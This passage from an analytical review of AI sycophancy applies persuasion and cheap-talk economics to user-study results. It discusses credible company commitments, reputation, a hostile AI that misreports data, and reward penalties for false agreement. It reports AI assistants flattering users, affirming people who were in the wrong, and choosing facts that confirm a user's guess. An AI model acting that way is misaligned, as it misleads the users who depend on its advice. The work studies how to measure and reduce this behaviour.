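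If she knew π exactly, sycophancy could hardly raise her risk. Each reply multiplies her odds on the false state by the ratio of its probability in the false state to its probability in the true state. When the replies come from the true state, this ratio averages 1, so her odds also average 1 throughout the conversation. Her odds can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99, or about 1%, whatever the assistant's policy is. The impartial assistant already brings the risk close to that limit.

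The same limit applies to the informed user's risk averaged over all the sycophancy rates (π) she considers possible, so her risk can exceed the limit at some rates if it is lower at others. When the assistant can invent facts, her risk is greatest at low and middling rates. A very sycophantic assistant agrees with her so reliably that she soon notices and stops learning from it, and her belief stays near 50%. At a middling rate, some replies contain information, and she can mistake a run of flattery for evidence.

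Sycophancy is harder for her to detect when the assistant selects true facts than when it invents them. An assistant with π = 1 that can invent facts agrees with her every time. One that must tell the truth sometimes has no fact to support her opinion, so it agrees 84% of the time when she states the true opinion and 64% when she states the false one. An impartial assistant would agree 60% and 40% of the time in the same two cases. The truthful sycophant's occasional disagreements make it look more independent than it is, which is probably why the informed user was at greater risk from it than from the assistant that could invent facts.

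The simulations measure harm by counting spirals, conversations in which the user's confidence in the false state reaches 99% at any point, even if she recovers later. This measure leaves out users who become equally sure of the truth. When sycophancy is low, informed users on average grow more confident of the truth. Sycophancy therefore makes rare spirals more common in the simulations, but the advice could still be useful on average. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but note that a small fraction of a billion users is still a very large number of people.

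### When the examples only fit the user's theory

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a similar problem and test it on people. Their user has a set of hypotheses h, with probabilities p(h), and tells the assistant one of them, drawn from those probabilities. The assistant replies with an example d that fits it. Across all the hypotheses she might have stated, d then appears with probability

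Σ p(d | h) p(h)

That is how likely she thought d was before she asked. So her beliefs after the reply must average to her beliefs before it, and the truth doesn't affect them. On average, a group of such users gets no closer to the truth, though each user tends to become surer of her own guess.

The experiment used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two", and then look at examples that fit their guess. Over three rounds, 557 participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess, said how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

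| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Used random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm the guess. It could have that effect by supplying only true sequences, so this is selection of facts, as in the disclosure models. In a fifth condition, where the chatbot had instructions to be agreeable but none about sequences, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

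The large gap in the table is between the ordinary chatbot and random examples of the true rule, which are close to an ideal source of evidence for this puzzle. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary one was worse than no help. The puzzle is also abstract, and participants had little at stake.

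### When the user's own conduct is in question

A user who describes a quarrel supplies most of the facts and has a reason to want a particular answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. In online forum posts where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

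The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum's members had judged the person to be wrong, then read a reply that affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the ratings after affirming replies minus the ratings after disapproving ones.

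| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

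Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. The label gave them less information than an informed user has in the theory, because it identifies the sender but not how often the sender sides with people who are in the wrong. Some participants described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests they were closer to the theory's naive user. Those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected.

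Because one chatbot affirmed and the other disapproved, the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one, in a separate test with 1,099 people. It found that after a single conversation, people who talked to a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. The outcomes differ from those in the earlier experiments, but the result suggests that part of the measured gap came from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

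### When the assistant knows things the user has missed

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared sycophantic advice with no advice. They gave 1,510 American participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided on their own, or after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. The default opening message told the assistant which way they leaned.

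The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by every measure in the study. It tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their first leanings. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

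Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the assistant would push people further in the direction they already leaned. The estimates pointed towards smaller gaps in 25 of the 30 tasks, so the effect was fairly general. Only one task, which asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of larger gaps.

Advice that mostly supports a user's leaning can still move her away from it if she has already thought of the supporting reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has thought of three quarters of the reasons for her leaning and a quarter of the reasons against it. The assistant mentions three reasons for and two against. On average, 0.75 of the supporting reasons and 1.5 of the opposing ones are new to her, so two thirds of the new reasons count against her leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this explanation and two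 others. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen, and some users may discount the assistant's enthusiasm, as informed users would in the theory. The experiment doesn't separate the three explanations.

The more sycophantic assistant, whose considerations supported the user 77% of the time, reduced the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy thus cancelled most of the benefit of the advice, but it did not leave people more polarised than if they had decided alone.

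### How these results fit together

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. More sycophancy moved people towards their initial view in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, and affirming replies did the same in the study of conflicts. The experiments differ in the alternative they compare with a sycophantic assistant. Such an assistant can be better than no adviser and worse than an impartial one, because it supplies information as well as agreement.

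How much information the assistant supplies depends on the task. In the investment and forecasting tasks, it could explain a calculation or mention a risk that the user had overlooked. In the number puzzle, it contributed only more examples, which tended to fit the user's guess. When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant knows only her side, so a reply that merely affirms her gives her little new information.

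The chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were too short to produce a catastrophic spiral. They lasted about three minutes and included four or five replies from the assistant, while the naive user in the simulations needs at least twelve to reach 99%. An experiment that reports average effects would also probably miss an outcome that affected one user in a hundred.

The best evidence so far on longer use comes from a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people. Some had no assistant, and the rest had 12 conversations with one about personal matters on which uncritical support could do harm. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt no more certain of their views than users of a neutral one, and certainty did not increase over the three weeks. This result is reassuring about the typical user, but the assistant forgot each conversation before the next, which removes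 one way a spiral could build. Users of the sycophantic assistant did come to feel better understood by it, and they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### Whether users prefer sycophancy

An assistant trained on approval will be sycophantic only as far as users reward it, and studies seem to conflict on how much they do. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice after an affirming reply. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66, but exchanged about as many messages with each.

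Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants and choose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant over a neutral one and one that challenged the user. People who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found a slight preference for the less sycophantic assistant. Their participants rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. But their ordinary assistant was already about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant was less sycophantic than that ordinary assistant because a second step removed validating language from its replies.

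The simplest reading is that approval rises as an assistant becomes more supportive, up to roughly the level of current products, and then levels off or falls. The type of question probably matters too, since people discussing a personal problem may want to feel understood, while people making a paid forecast want to be right. If this reading is correct, training on users' immediate reactions would give developers little reason to make assistants less sycophantic, though it would not make them ever more so.

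## Making the assistant's policy credible

Even if users' immediate reactions reward flattery, a company could promise that its assistant will praise only plans that deserve it. Such a promise helps users only if they can rely on it, and researchers who model deployed assistants make opposite assumptions about whether users can.

### Whether a deployed assistant can commit

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that each AI company commits to a rule for continuing any conversation, and that the user knows these rules when she decides how to use the assistants. They compare this to fixing a language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and then deploying it. One set of weights serves many users, so the company can't revise its rule after seeing a particular user's plan.

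Calvano and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their sender learns from reward one message at a time, so it can only play cheap talk.

The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns training and the other concerns what happens after release. If training on approval has produced an assistant that praises every plan, freezing its weights makes this policy dependable, but the praise still carries no information. To find the policy a Bayesian persuader would choose, the company would have to compare whole policies by how users respond once they understand each one. It could do this by giving different versions to different groups for months, since a short trial only measures how people react before they have learned how informative each version's praise is.

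Fixed weights also don't determine everything the user sees. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within days of the April 2025 update, before it restored the earlier model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the company's published rules describe the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory and custom instructions. Memory in effect gives each user a different policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when a model had a profile of the user, so what a tester learns from a fresh account may not hold for someone with a long history.

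A deployed assistant has some of the stability that commitment requires, as long as the company doesn't change its version or instructions. It falls short of full commitment mainly because users don't know its policy. A model of partial commitment therefore seems more accurate than one that assumes full commitment or none.

### Promises that hold only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies the partial commitment introduced earlier. The message follows the sender's official policy with probability ρ, which the paper calls the sender's credibility, and otherwise the sender can override the policy.

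In the café example, an assistant that overrides its policy always praises the plan. Even if the official policy is completely truthful, the user's belief after praise is only

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − ρ))

This reaches 0.5 when ρ is 4/7 (about 57%). Below that level, she ignores all praise and approval is 0. At or above it, the assistant can get 0.6 approval, as much as with full commitment, by making the official policy stricter to compensate for the overrides. With ρ = 0.8, for example, the assistant praises two in seven unsound plans under the official policy instead of three in seven.

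Approval thus jumps from 0 to 0.6 at a single level of credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues call the matching drop, when credibility falls below that level, a *collapse of trust*. They prove that a collapse occurs, for some prior and some level of credibility, unless the sender gets its best possible payoff whenever the receiver learns the truth. A collapse rarely happens at ρ = 1, so an almost perfect promise is usually worth almost as much as a perfect one. The threshold depends on how sure the user needs to be before she invests. If she needs to be 90% sure, it rises from 57% to 95%.

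Lower credibility can also make the sender reveal more. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a political leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible and has the central bank report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, and doesn't invest if it is less than 25% sure.

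If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best policy is to have it report good news in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news. Its average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

Now suppose the leader can override the bank a third of the time. The same report would no longer persuade the firm to invest heavily, so the leader commissions a completely accurate one. Even allowing for the overrides, good news then leaves the firm exactly 75% sure that the economy is good, and bad news proves that it is bad. If a large investment counts as 2 and a small one as 1, average investment falls from 3/2 to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to 1/3.

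The café user can't benefit in this way, because the assistant's criticism is already completely reliable and it has no bad news left to give up. A user who could also try a market stall before opening a café is more like the firm. A little commitment doesn't help the leader, who can do no better than babbling if the bank is independent less than two thirds of the time. The user's savings problem is different. It is based on Crawford and Sobel's standard example, where both sides gain if the sender can commit with some positive probability instead of none, according to a result by Min (2021) that Lipnowski and colleagues cite.

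These results assume that the two sides play the sender's preferred equilibrium. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) points out that this assumption is harder to defend when the sender's commitment is weak, because a sender that can't bind itself may also be unable to steer the receiver.

### When only the praise rate is public

A company might find it easier to publish how often its assistant praises plans than to prove which plans it praises. Lin and Liu (2022) analyse this kind of commitment in *Credible Persuasion*. They call a policy credible if the sender can't gain by changing which states lead to which messages while keeping each message's overall frequency the same.

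Lin and Liu's first example has the same numbers as the café. A dealer's cars are good with probability 0.3, and with full commitment she would pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 60%. But suppose the buyer sees only the pass rate. An unsold good car is worth more to the dealer than an unsold bad one, so she would rather sell the bad ones. She can fail every good car and pass 6/7 of the bad ones without changing the pass rate. Lin and Liu show that no car sells under any credible policy.

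They contrast this with a school that wants employers to hire all its students but gains more from placing a good student than a weak one. Swapping the grades of a good student and a weak one would leave the grade distribution unchanged and make the school worse off, so its best policy under full commitment is credible.

The café assistant falls between these cases. It earns the same approval for praising any plan, so it gains nothing by praising an unsound plan in place of a sound one. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. An assistant held to a public praise rate of 60% could therefore sustain the policy that earns the most approval, even though nobody could see how it treated any particular plan.

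The praise rate alone is less informative than this suggests. If 30% of plans are sound and the assistant praises 60%, at most half of the praised plans are sound. If it praises 90%, at most a third are. But if it praises 30%, it could be praising every sound plan or only unsound ones. A user can therefore conclude from a high praise rate that praise is weak evidence, but can conclude very little from a low one without also knowing the assistant's incentives.

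Those incentives need only slightly favor praising one kind of plan over the other. If raters sometimes notice when an assistant praises a bad plan, praising sound plans earns slightly more approval, and the assistant resembles the school. If people with weak plans are more grateful for reassurance, it resembles the car dealer.

Users also differ in how much they reward praise, whatever the quality of their plans. If praise earns two units of approval from users who hope for it and one from everyone else, the assistant could praise a hopeful user with an unsound plan instead of an indifferent user with a sound one. Approval would rise while the overall rate of praise stayed the same. To rule this out, a company would have to publish separate rates for users who have shown what they hope to hear and users who haven't.

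### A laboratory test of commitment

Fréchette and colleagues ran an experiment with 384 New York University students to test how people use commitment. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver won $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. The message came from the sender's announced policy with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and otherwise from a revision the sender made secretly after learning the colour. In half the groups senders could send any message, and in the other half they could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

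The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make, where 0 means the messages were useless and 1 means they revealed everything.

| Chance that the announced policy applies | Uncheckable messages, predicted | Uncheckable messages, observed | Checkable messages, predicted | Checkable messages, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
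| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved both columns of results in the predicted direction. With uncheckable messages and 80% commitment, senders' announced policies scored 0.43 and their secret revisions scored 0.02, so most senders understood that they should promise information and then break the promise. Receivers understood this too, and mostly ignored the announced policy when it applied 20% of the time but responded strongly to it when it always applied.

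The theory fails in the bottom row, where it predicts that checkability makes no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who were *commitment-blind*, meaning they behaved as if they had no commitment. Such a sender sends uninformative messages when they are uncheckable and reveals everything when they are checkable.

This is a reason for assistants to put more effort into checkable claims than into promises about policy. The experiment's conditions also favored commitment, because participants knew exactly how likely the announced policy was to apply, saw that policy in full and learned the outcome after each of 25 rounds. Users of an assistant have almost none of this information.

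### Rules, tests, open weights and notice of changes

Companies and outside researchers already use several methods that could make an assistant's policy better known. These methods differ in what they reveal and who can check it.

| Device | What it makes visible | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | What the company intends | Anyone can read them, but only testing shows whether the assistant follows them |
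| The company's own test results | Average behaviour on a measure the company chose | Outsiders, if the company releases the test material |
| Outside tests | How one version behaves on the testers' prompts | Anyone who can repeat the test |
| Open weights | The whole model, without the instructions and memory that a service adds | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Notice of changes | That a new version has replaced an old one | Users, for the changes the company announces |

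OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, makes avoiding sycophancy a default. OpenAI also pledges never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge covers hidden instructions, but outsiders would need to see those messages to verify it. The company describes the document as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour, so a reader can't tell which rules today's model follows.

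Anthropic also tells its assistant, Claude, to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers its general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit the document. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always follow the document, and commits to being open about departures from it, for example in its models' system cards.

Neither company's rules give the frequencies a user needs to apply Bayes' rule. She can't tell from "Avoid sycophancy" whether the assistant praises 5% of unsound plans or 40%. But outsiders can use published rules to identify a breach. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, gives the GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between those rules and how models behave.

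OpenAI has measured this gap more broadly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results on 596 prompts covering all the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures are all above the café user's threshold of 57%, but they shouldn't be read as values of ρ because they average over every kind of rule, from formatting to safety. Guo and Wolfe also used simple everyday prompts and another OpenAI model as the grader. An assistant could score 87% overall and still break the rule on sycophancy most of the time when a user badly wants praise.

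Anthropic's figures on personal guidance, which Willison (2026) quotes, show that an overall sycophancy rate can be much lower than the rate on particular topics. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Using real conversations is an advantage over test prompts, but it makes the measurement hard for outsiders to repeat. The classifier assessed whether praise was proportionate to merit, and it had to judge merit from the conversation, where the user had usually supplied most of the facts.

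A test with known answers would avoid that problem. Testers would need roughly 380 plans known to be unsound to estimate, within about five percentage points, how often an assistant praises such plans. Running them would cost very little, but it would be hard to find enough business plans whose quality is beyond dispute. The testers would also have to vary what the user seems to hope for and keep the assistant from recognising the test. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a proposal by Chen and others (2024) to mix tests with real tasks so that an AI can't tell them apart. With enough tests, a misaligned AI that can't remember past tasks perfectly either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection.

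Open weights make testing easier because the company can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a test result stays valid for that copy. Most people use models through a service, though, and can't see whether it runs the same weights or what instructions it adds.

Users of closed models have to rely on the developer to tell them when a model changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce new models and changes to the Model Spec, such as a revision on 18 August 2026 that clarified how assistants should handle false premises. These announcements warn users that what they have learned about the assistant may be out of date, but they would be more useful if they compared the praise rates of the new and old versions. Users also can't choose to keep a version they understand. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the company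 withdrew five older ChatGPT models in February 2026, including GPT-4o, which still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. Withdrawing a version can therefore also protect users.

### Reputation

A company that expects to advise the same users for years might keep its promises to protect its reputation. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers an adviser who may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. The adviser and receiver meet repeatedly, and the receiver learns each time whether the advice was right. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, so that it looks like a friend, and then to mislead the receiver when a lot is at stake.

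An assistant could produce the same pattern without planning to. If part of its training rewards correct answers to checkable questions and another part rewards approval, it will answer a user's spreadsheet questions correctly but flatter her plans for a café. If she trusts its business advice because it has always been right about her spreadsheets, she makes the same mistake as Sobel's receiver.

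Reputation can also make an honest adviser less truthful. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Morris shows that an adviser who shares the receiver's interests may avoid saying what a biased adviser would say, even when it is true. Suppose the café user thinks there is a 60% chance that her assistant is honest and a 40% chance that it praises everything. If the honest kind tells the truth, praise lowers the chance that her assistant is honest to

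(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.31

while criticism raises it to 100%. An honest assistant that cares enough about her future trust will therefore criticise a sound plan. Morris finds that if the adviser's concern for reputation is strong enough, no information gets through.

If outsiders judge an assistant by how often it agrees or praises, companies that want to avoid headlines about sycophancy have an incentive to make it criticise good plans, because doing so improves its score. A published sycophancy rate should therefore appear beside a rate of undeserved criticism.

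*Persuasion for the long run* examines a sender whose credibility comes only from wanting to maintain a public record of accuracy. Persuasion often requires wasteful punishments when all feedback is public, even if the record is perfectly accurate. But if the record shows only coarse summary statistics, the sender can sustain any communication it prefers to cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion, without this waste. A periodic accuracy score might therefore make a promise more credible than a complete log of hits and misses would.

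However, the record has to measure accuracy, and the ratings companies collect mostly measure approval. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to an assistant that had affirmed them when other people thought they were wrong, so an assistant that flatters builds a good reputation among such users.

### An assistant that might be hostile

Reputation and testing take time, so someone may have to decide how far to rely on an AI before either has revealed much about it. Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who uses an AI's help to choose which patients to treat. The AI is either perfectly aligned or tries to do as much harm as possible. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who needed the treatment and loses 1 for each who didn't. The AI reports how some characteristic of the patients relates to their need for treatment, and its report has to agree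 with what the designer already knows.

Suppose that 40% of patients need treatment and that the characteristic divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer earns 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does, which matches the known total of 40%. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

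The designer can limit the damage by letting the AI see only characteristics that single out a small part of the population. For example, a lender might know that 30% of café plans are sound and, without advice, would fund no plans at all. If the AI can single out 30% of the plans, the lender gains 0.3 per plan at best and loses 0.3 at worst. If it can single out only 5%, the lender gains 0.05 at best and loses 0.05 at worst. Because gains and losses shrink together, a lender who cares more about the best case should use the AI fully, and one who cares more about the worst case should not use it at all. Fudenberg and Liang find that an intermediate choice can be best when the shares of good and bad cases are closer to equal.

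An assistant that merely seeks approval is much less dangerous than this hostile AI, and easier to catch. If it told the lender that every plan was sound, the claim would contradict the known 30%. A user with a single plan can't make this check, but she can still limit how much of her savings depends on the assistant's advice.

### Which policy the company would choose

If the assistant's policy is credible, users can trust the assistant to follow it, but the company still chooses the policy. Even if an auditor guaranteed that the assistant in the café example followed the approval-maximising policy, the user would be right only 70% of the time, the same as without an assistant.

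A truthful policy helps her even if the company doesn't always keep to it. If the assistant follows such a policy 80% of the time and praises every plan the rest of the time, it praises one unsound plan in five, and she is right 86% of the time. If it followed the approval-maximising policy 80% of the time instead, she would be only 44% sure that a plan it praised was sound, so she would ignore the praise and remain right 70% of the time.

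The less useful promise, if kept in full, earns twice as much approval as the truthful one, so the company has a reason to prefer it. An auditor who only confirms that the assistant follows whatever policy the company announces would therefore do little for users. A standard that also limited undeserved praise would do more. If the assistant praised every sound plan and at most 10% of unsound ones, the café user would be right at least 93% of the time.

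## Changing what is rewarded

Companies prefer flattering policies because the reward includes user approval. If the reward also penalized the assistant for misleading the user, honesty could score higher than flattery, even if nobody trusted the company's promises.

### A penalty for false encouragement

Suppose the café assistant still earns 1 whenever the user goes ahead, but loses c on average each time it says "go ahead" about an unsound plan. This average loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance that testers catch the false recommendation. If they catch one in ten, a penalty of 10 gives c = 1.

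If c is above 1, a lie costs more than it can ever earn, so the assistant tells the truth and a user who understands this is always right. If c is between 0 and 1, the assistant would praise every unsound plan if she believed it, and she would then stop believing it. In the informative equilibrium, both sides act partly at random:

1. The assistant says "go ahead" about every sound plan and 3/7 of unsound ones, as it would if it could commit to a policy. The user is therefore indifferent about following the advice.
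2. She follows it with probability c.
3. A lie then earns c in approval and costs c in penalties, so the assistant has no reason to lie more often or less often.

The user is again right only 70% of the time, the same as without an assistant. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.8 makes her twice as likely to follow a recommendation, but the recommendations are no more accurate. Only the assistant benefits, because its average payoff after penalties is 0.3c.

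A model trained against a fixed reward model responds more gradually to changes in the reward. The table shows results for the earlier starting model, which praises 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, after training with β = 3. The reward gives praise one point more than criticism, minus c if the praised plan is unsound. The table assumes that the user knows how often the trained model praises each kind of plan.

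| Expected penalty c | Unsound plans praised in equilibrium | User right in equilibrium | Unsound plans praised after training | User right after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 70% | 53% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 70% | 31% | 78% |
| 1 | 0 to 43% | 70 to 100% | 20% | 86% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Praise becomes useful here once c passes about 0.64, because the training formula keeps the model close to its starting point. Stronger training removes this advantage. With β = 10 and c = 0.8, the model praises 65% of unsound plans, and the user is back at 70%.

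### Penalties that grow with the exaggeration

A fixed penalty is the same for a slight overstatement and a large one. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) studies a sender whose penalty instead grows with the distance between its claim and the truth. The penalty could come from random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying.

Suppose the assistant in the investment game loses k times the square of its exaggeration, and the user knows how much it exaggerates and subtracts the right amount. If the assistant claims slightly more, she invests slightly more, which raises the payoff of an assistant with bias b by 2b per unit. The extra exaggeration lowers its payoff by 2k times its current exaggeration per unit. The gain and loss are equal when the assistant exaggerates by b/k, and its exaggeration climbs towards that level as the true share rises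 from zero.

The assistant gains nothing on average from exaggerating, but it can't stop, because if it told the plain truth, the user would still subtract the usual exaggeration and invest too little. Kartik compares this waste to education that people acquire only to signal their ability.

Full revelation is impossible at any k, because the claims run out at 100%. Low shares each get their own claim, while high shares crowd together at the top of the scale. Kartik's equilibrium conditions give these results for a bias of 0.04:

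| Cost of exaggeration k | Largest exaggeration by an assistant that reveals the share | Shares revealed exactly | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | – | None | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 37 points | Below about 62% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 4 points | Below about 94% | 0.00001 |

Even a modest penalty for lying greatly helps a user who can decode the claims. A user who took them literally would be far better off with k = 1 than with k = 0.1. As k approaches zero, claims become extremely inflated and Kartik's sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in, as in cheap talk.

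### Why tiny costs sometimes suffice

Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about small costs. The sender in that model incurs a cost for departing from a private *anchor*, such as an analyst's valuation model or an auditor's internal score, which may differ from the truth. With no cost, the game is cheap talk, but as a positive cost shrinks towards zero, there are equilibria in which the receiver learns almost everything.

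When the penalty for reporting far from the anchor is low, the sender moves its reports for different states far apart, and the random differences between anchors become small by comparison. The next table applies Bertomeu's formulas to a case in which the state and the anchor's error are normally distributed with the same variance, and c is the weight on the squared distance between the report and the anchor.

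| Cost weight c | Share of the receiver's uncertainty removed | Average exaggeration, as a multiple of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99 |

A strict penalty gives worse information in this model because it ties the report to the anchor, errors included.

Several assumptions separate this result from Kartik's. Reports have no upper limit, so the sender can always make a higher claim. The anchors vary at random, so any report can come from any state. Bertomeu considers only equilibria in which the receiver's response rises smoothly with the report. The cost grows without bound as the report moves away from the anchor. For full revelation in the limit, the sender must also gain more from a higher action when the state is higher, and a stability condition that Bertomeu assumes must hold.

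The café assistant does not meet most of these conditions. It has two messages, its penalty is the same for every false recommendation, and it gains as much when the user backs an unsound plan as when she backs a sound one. Bertomeu cites work by Caskey (2026) on bounded penalties, where the sender may pool low states and use only two messages. That setting is closer to the café assistant's.

For an assistant, the anchor might be the estimate in its private reasoning, if training penalised answers that differed from it. But relying on a very small penalty would be unwise, because probabilities and star ratings have a maximum, and few users could decode a figure inflated by 99 times the bias.

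### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising

Penalising false statements requires someone to recognise them. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement with a user who is wrong, and they work out how large the penalty must be. They look for a trained model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Many models meet this condition, including the starting model, but choosing that one would discard everything else learned in training. They therefore choose the qualifying model closest to the ordinary trained model, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

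They prove that exactly one model meets this description, and that developers would get it by training on the reward

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

for prompts x that convey a false belief, and on the unchanged reward for all others. As before, A is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, the formula gives λ = 1, which simply cancels the advantage. If training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero and nothing changes.

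A penalty may be needed even when corrections have the higher mean score. In the earlier example with a few charming replies, corrections scored 1, while one in twenty agreeing replies scored 5 and the rest scored 0. With light training (β = 0.1), no penalty is necessary. With β = 1, the penalty λ is about 1.12, so developers who train harder have to recalculate it.

The penalty in that example brings agreement back to 20% of replies. But it lowers the score of every agreeing reply equally, so training still favours the charming ones, and their share of agreeing replies rises from 5% to 89%. The assistant misleads people no more often than it did at the start, but it may do so more persuasively. The correction also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

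Computing a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ that keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test their correction, but they point to experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made the selected replies less sycophantic.

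### What the agreement penalty needs to know

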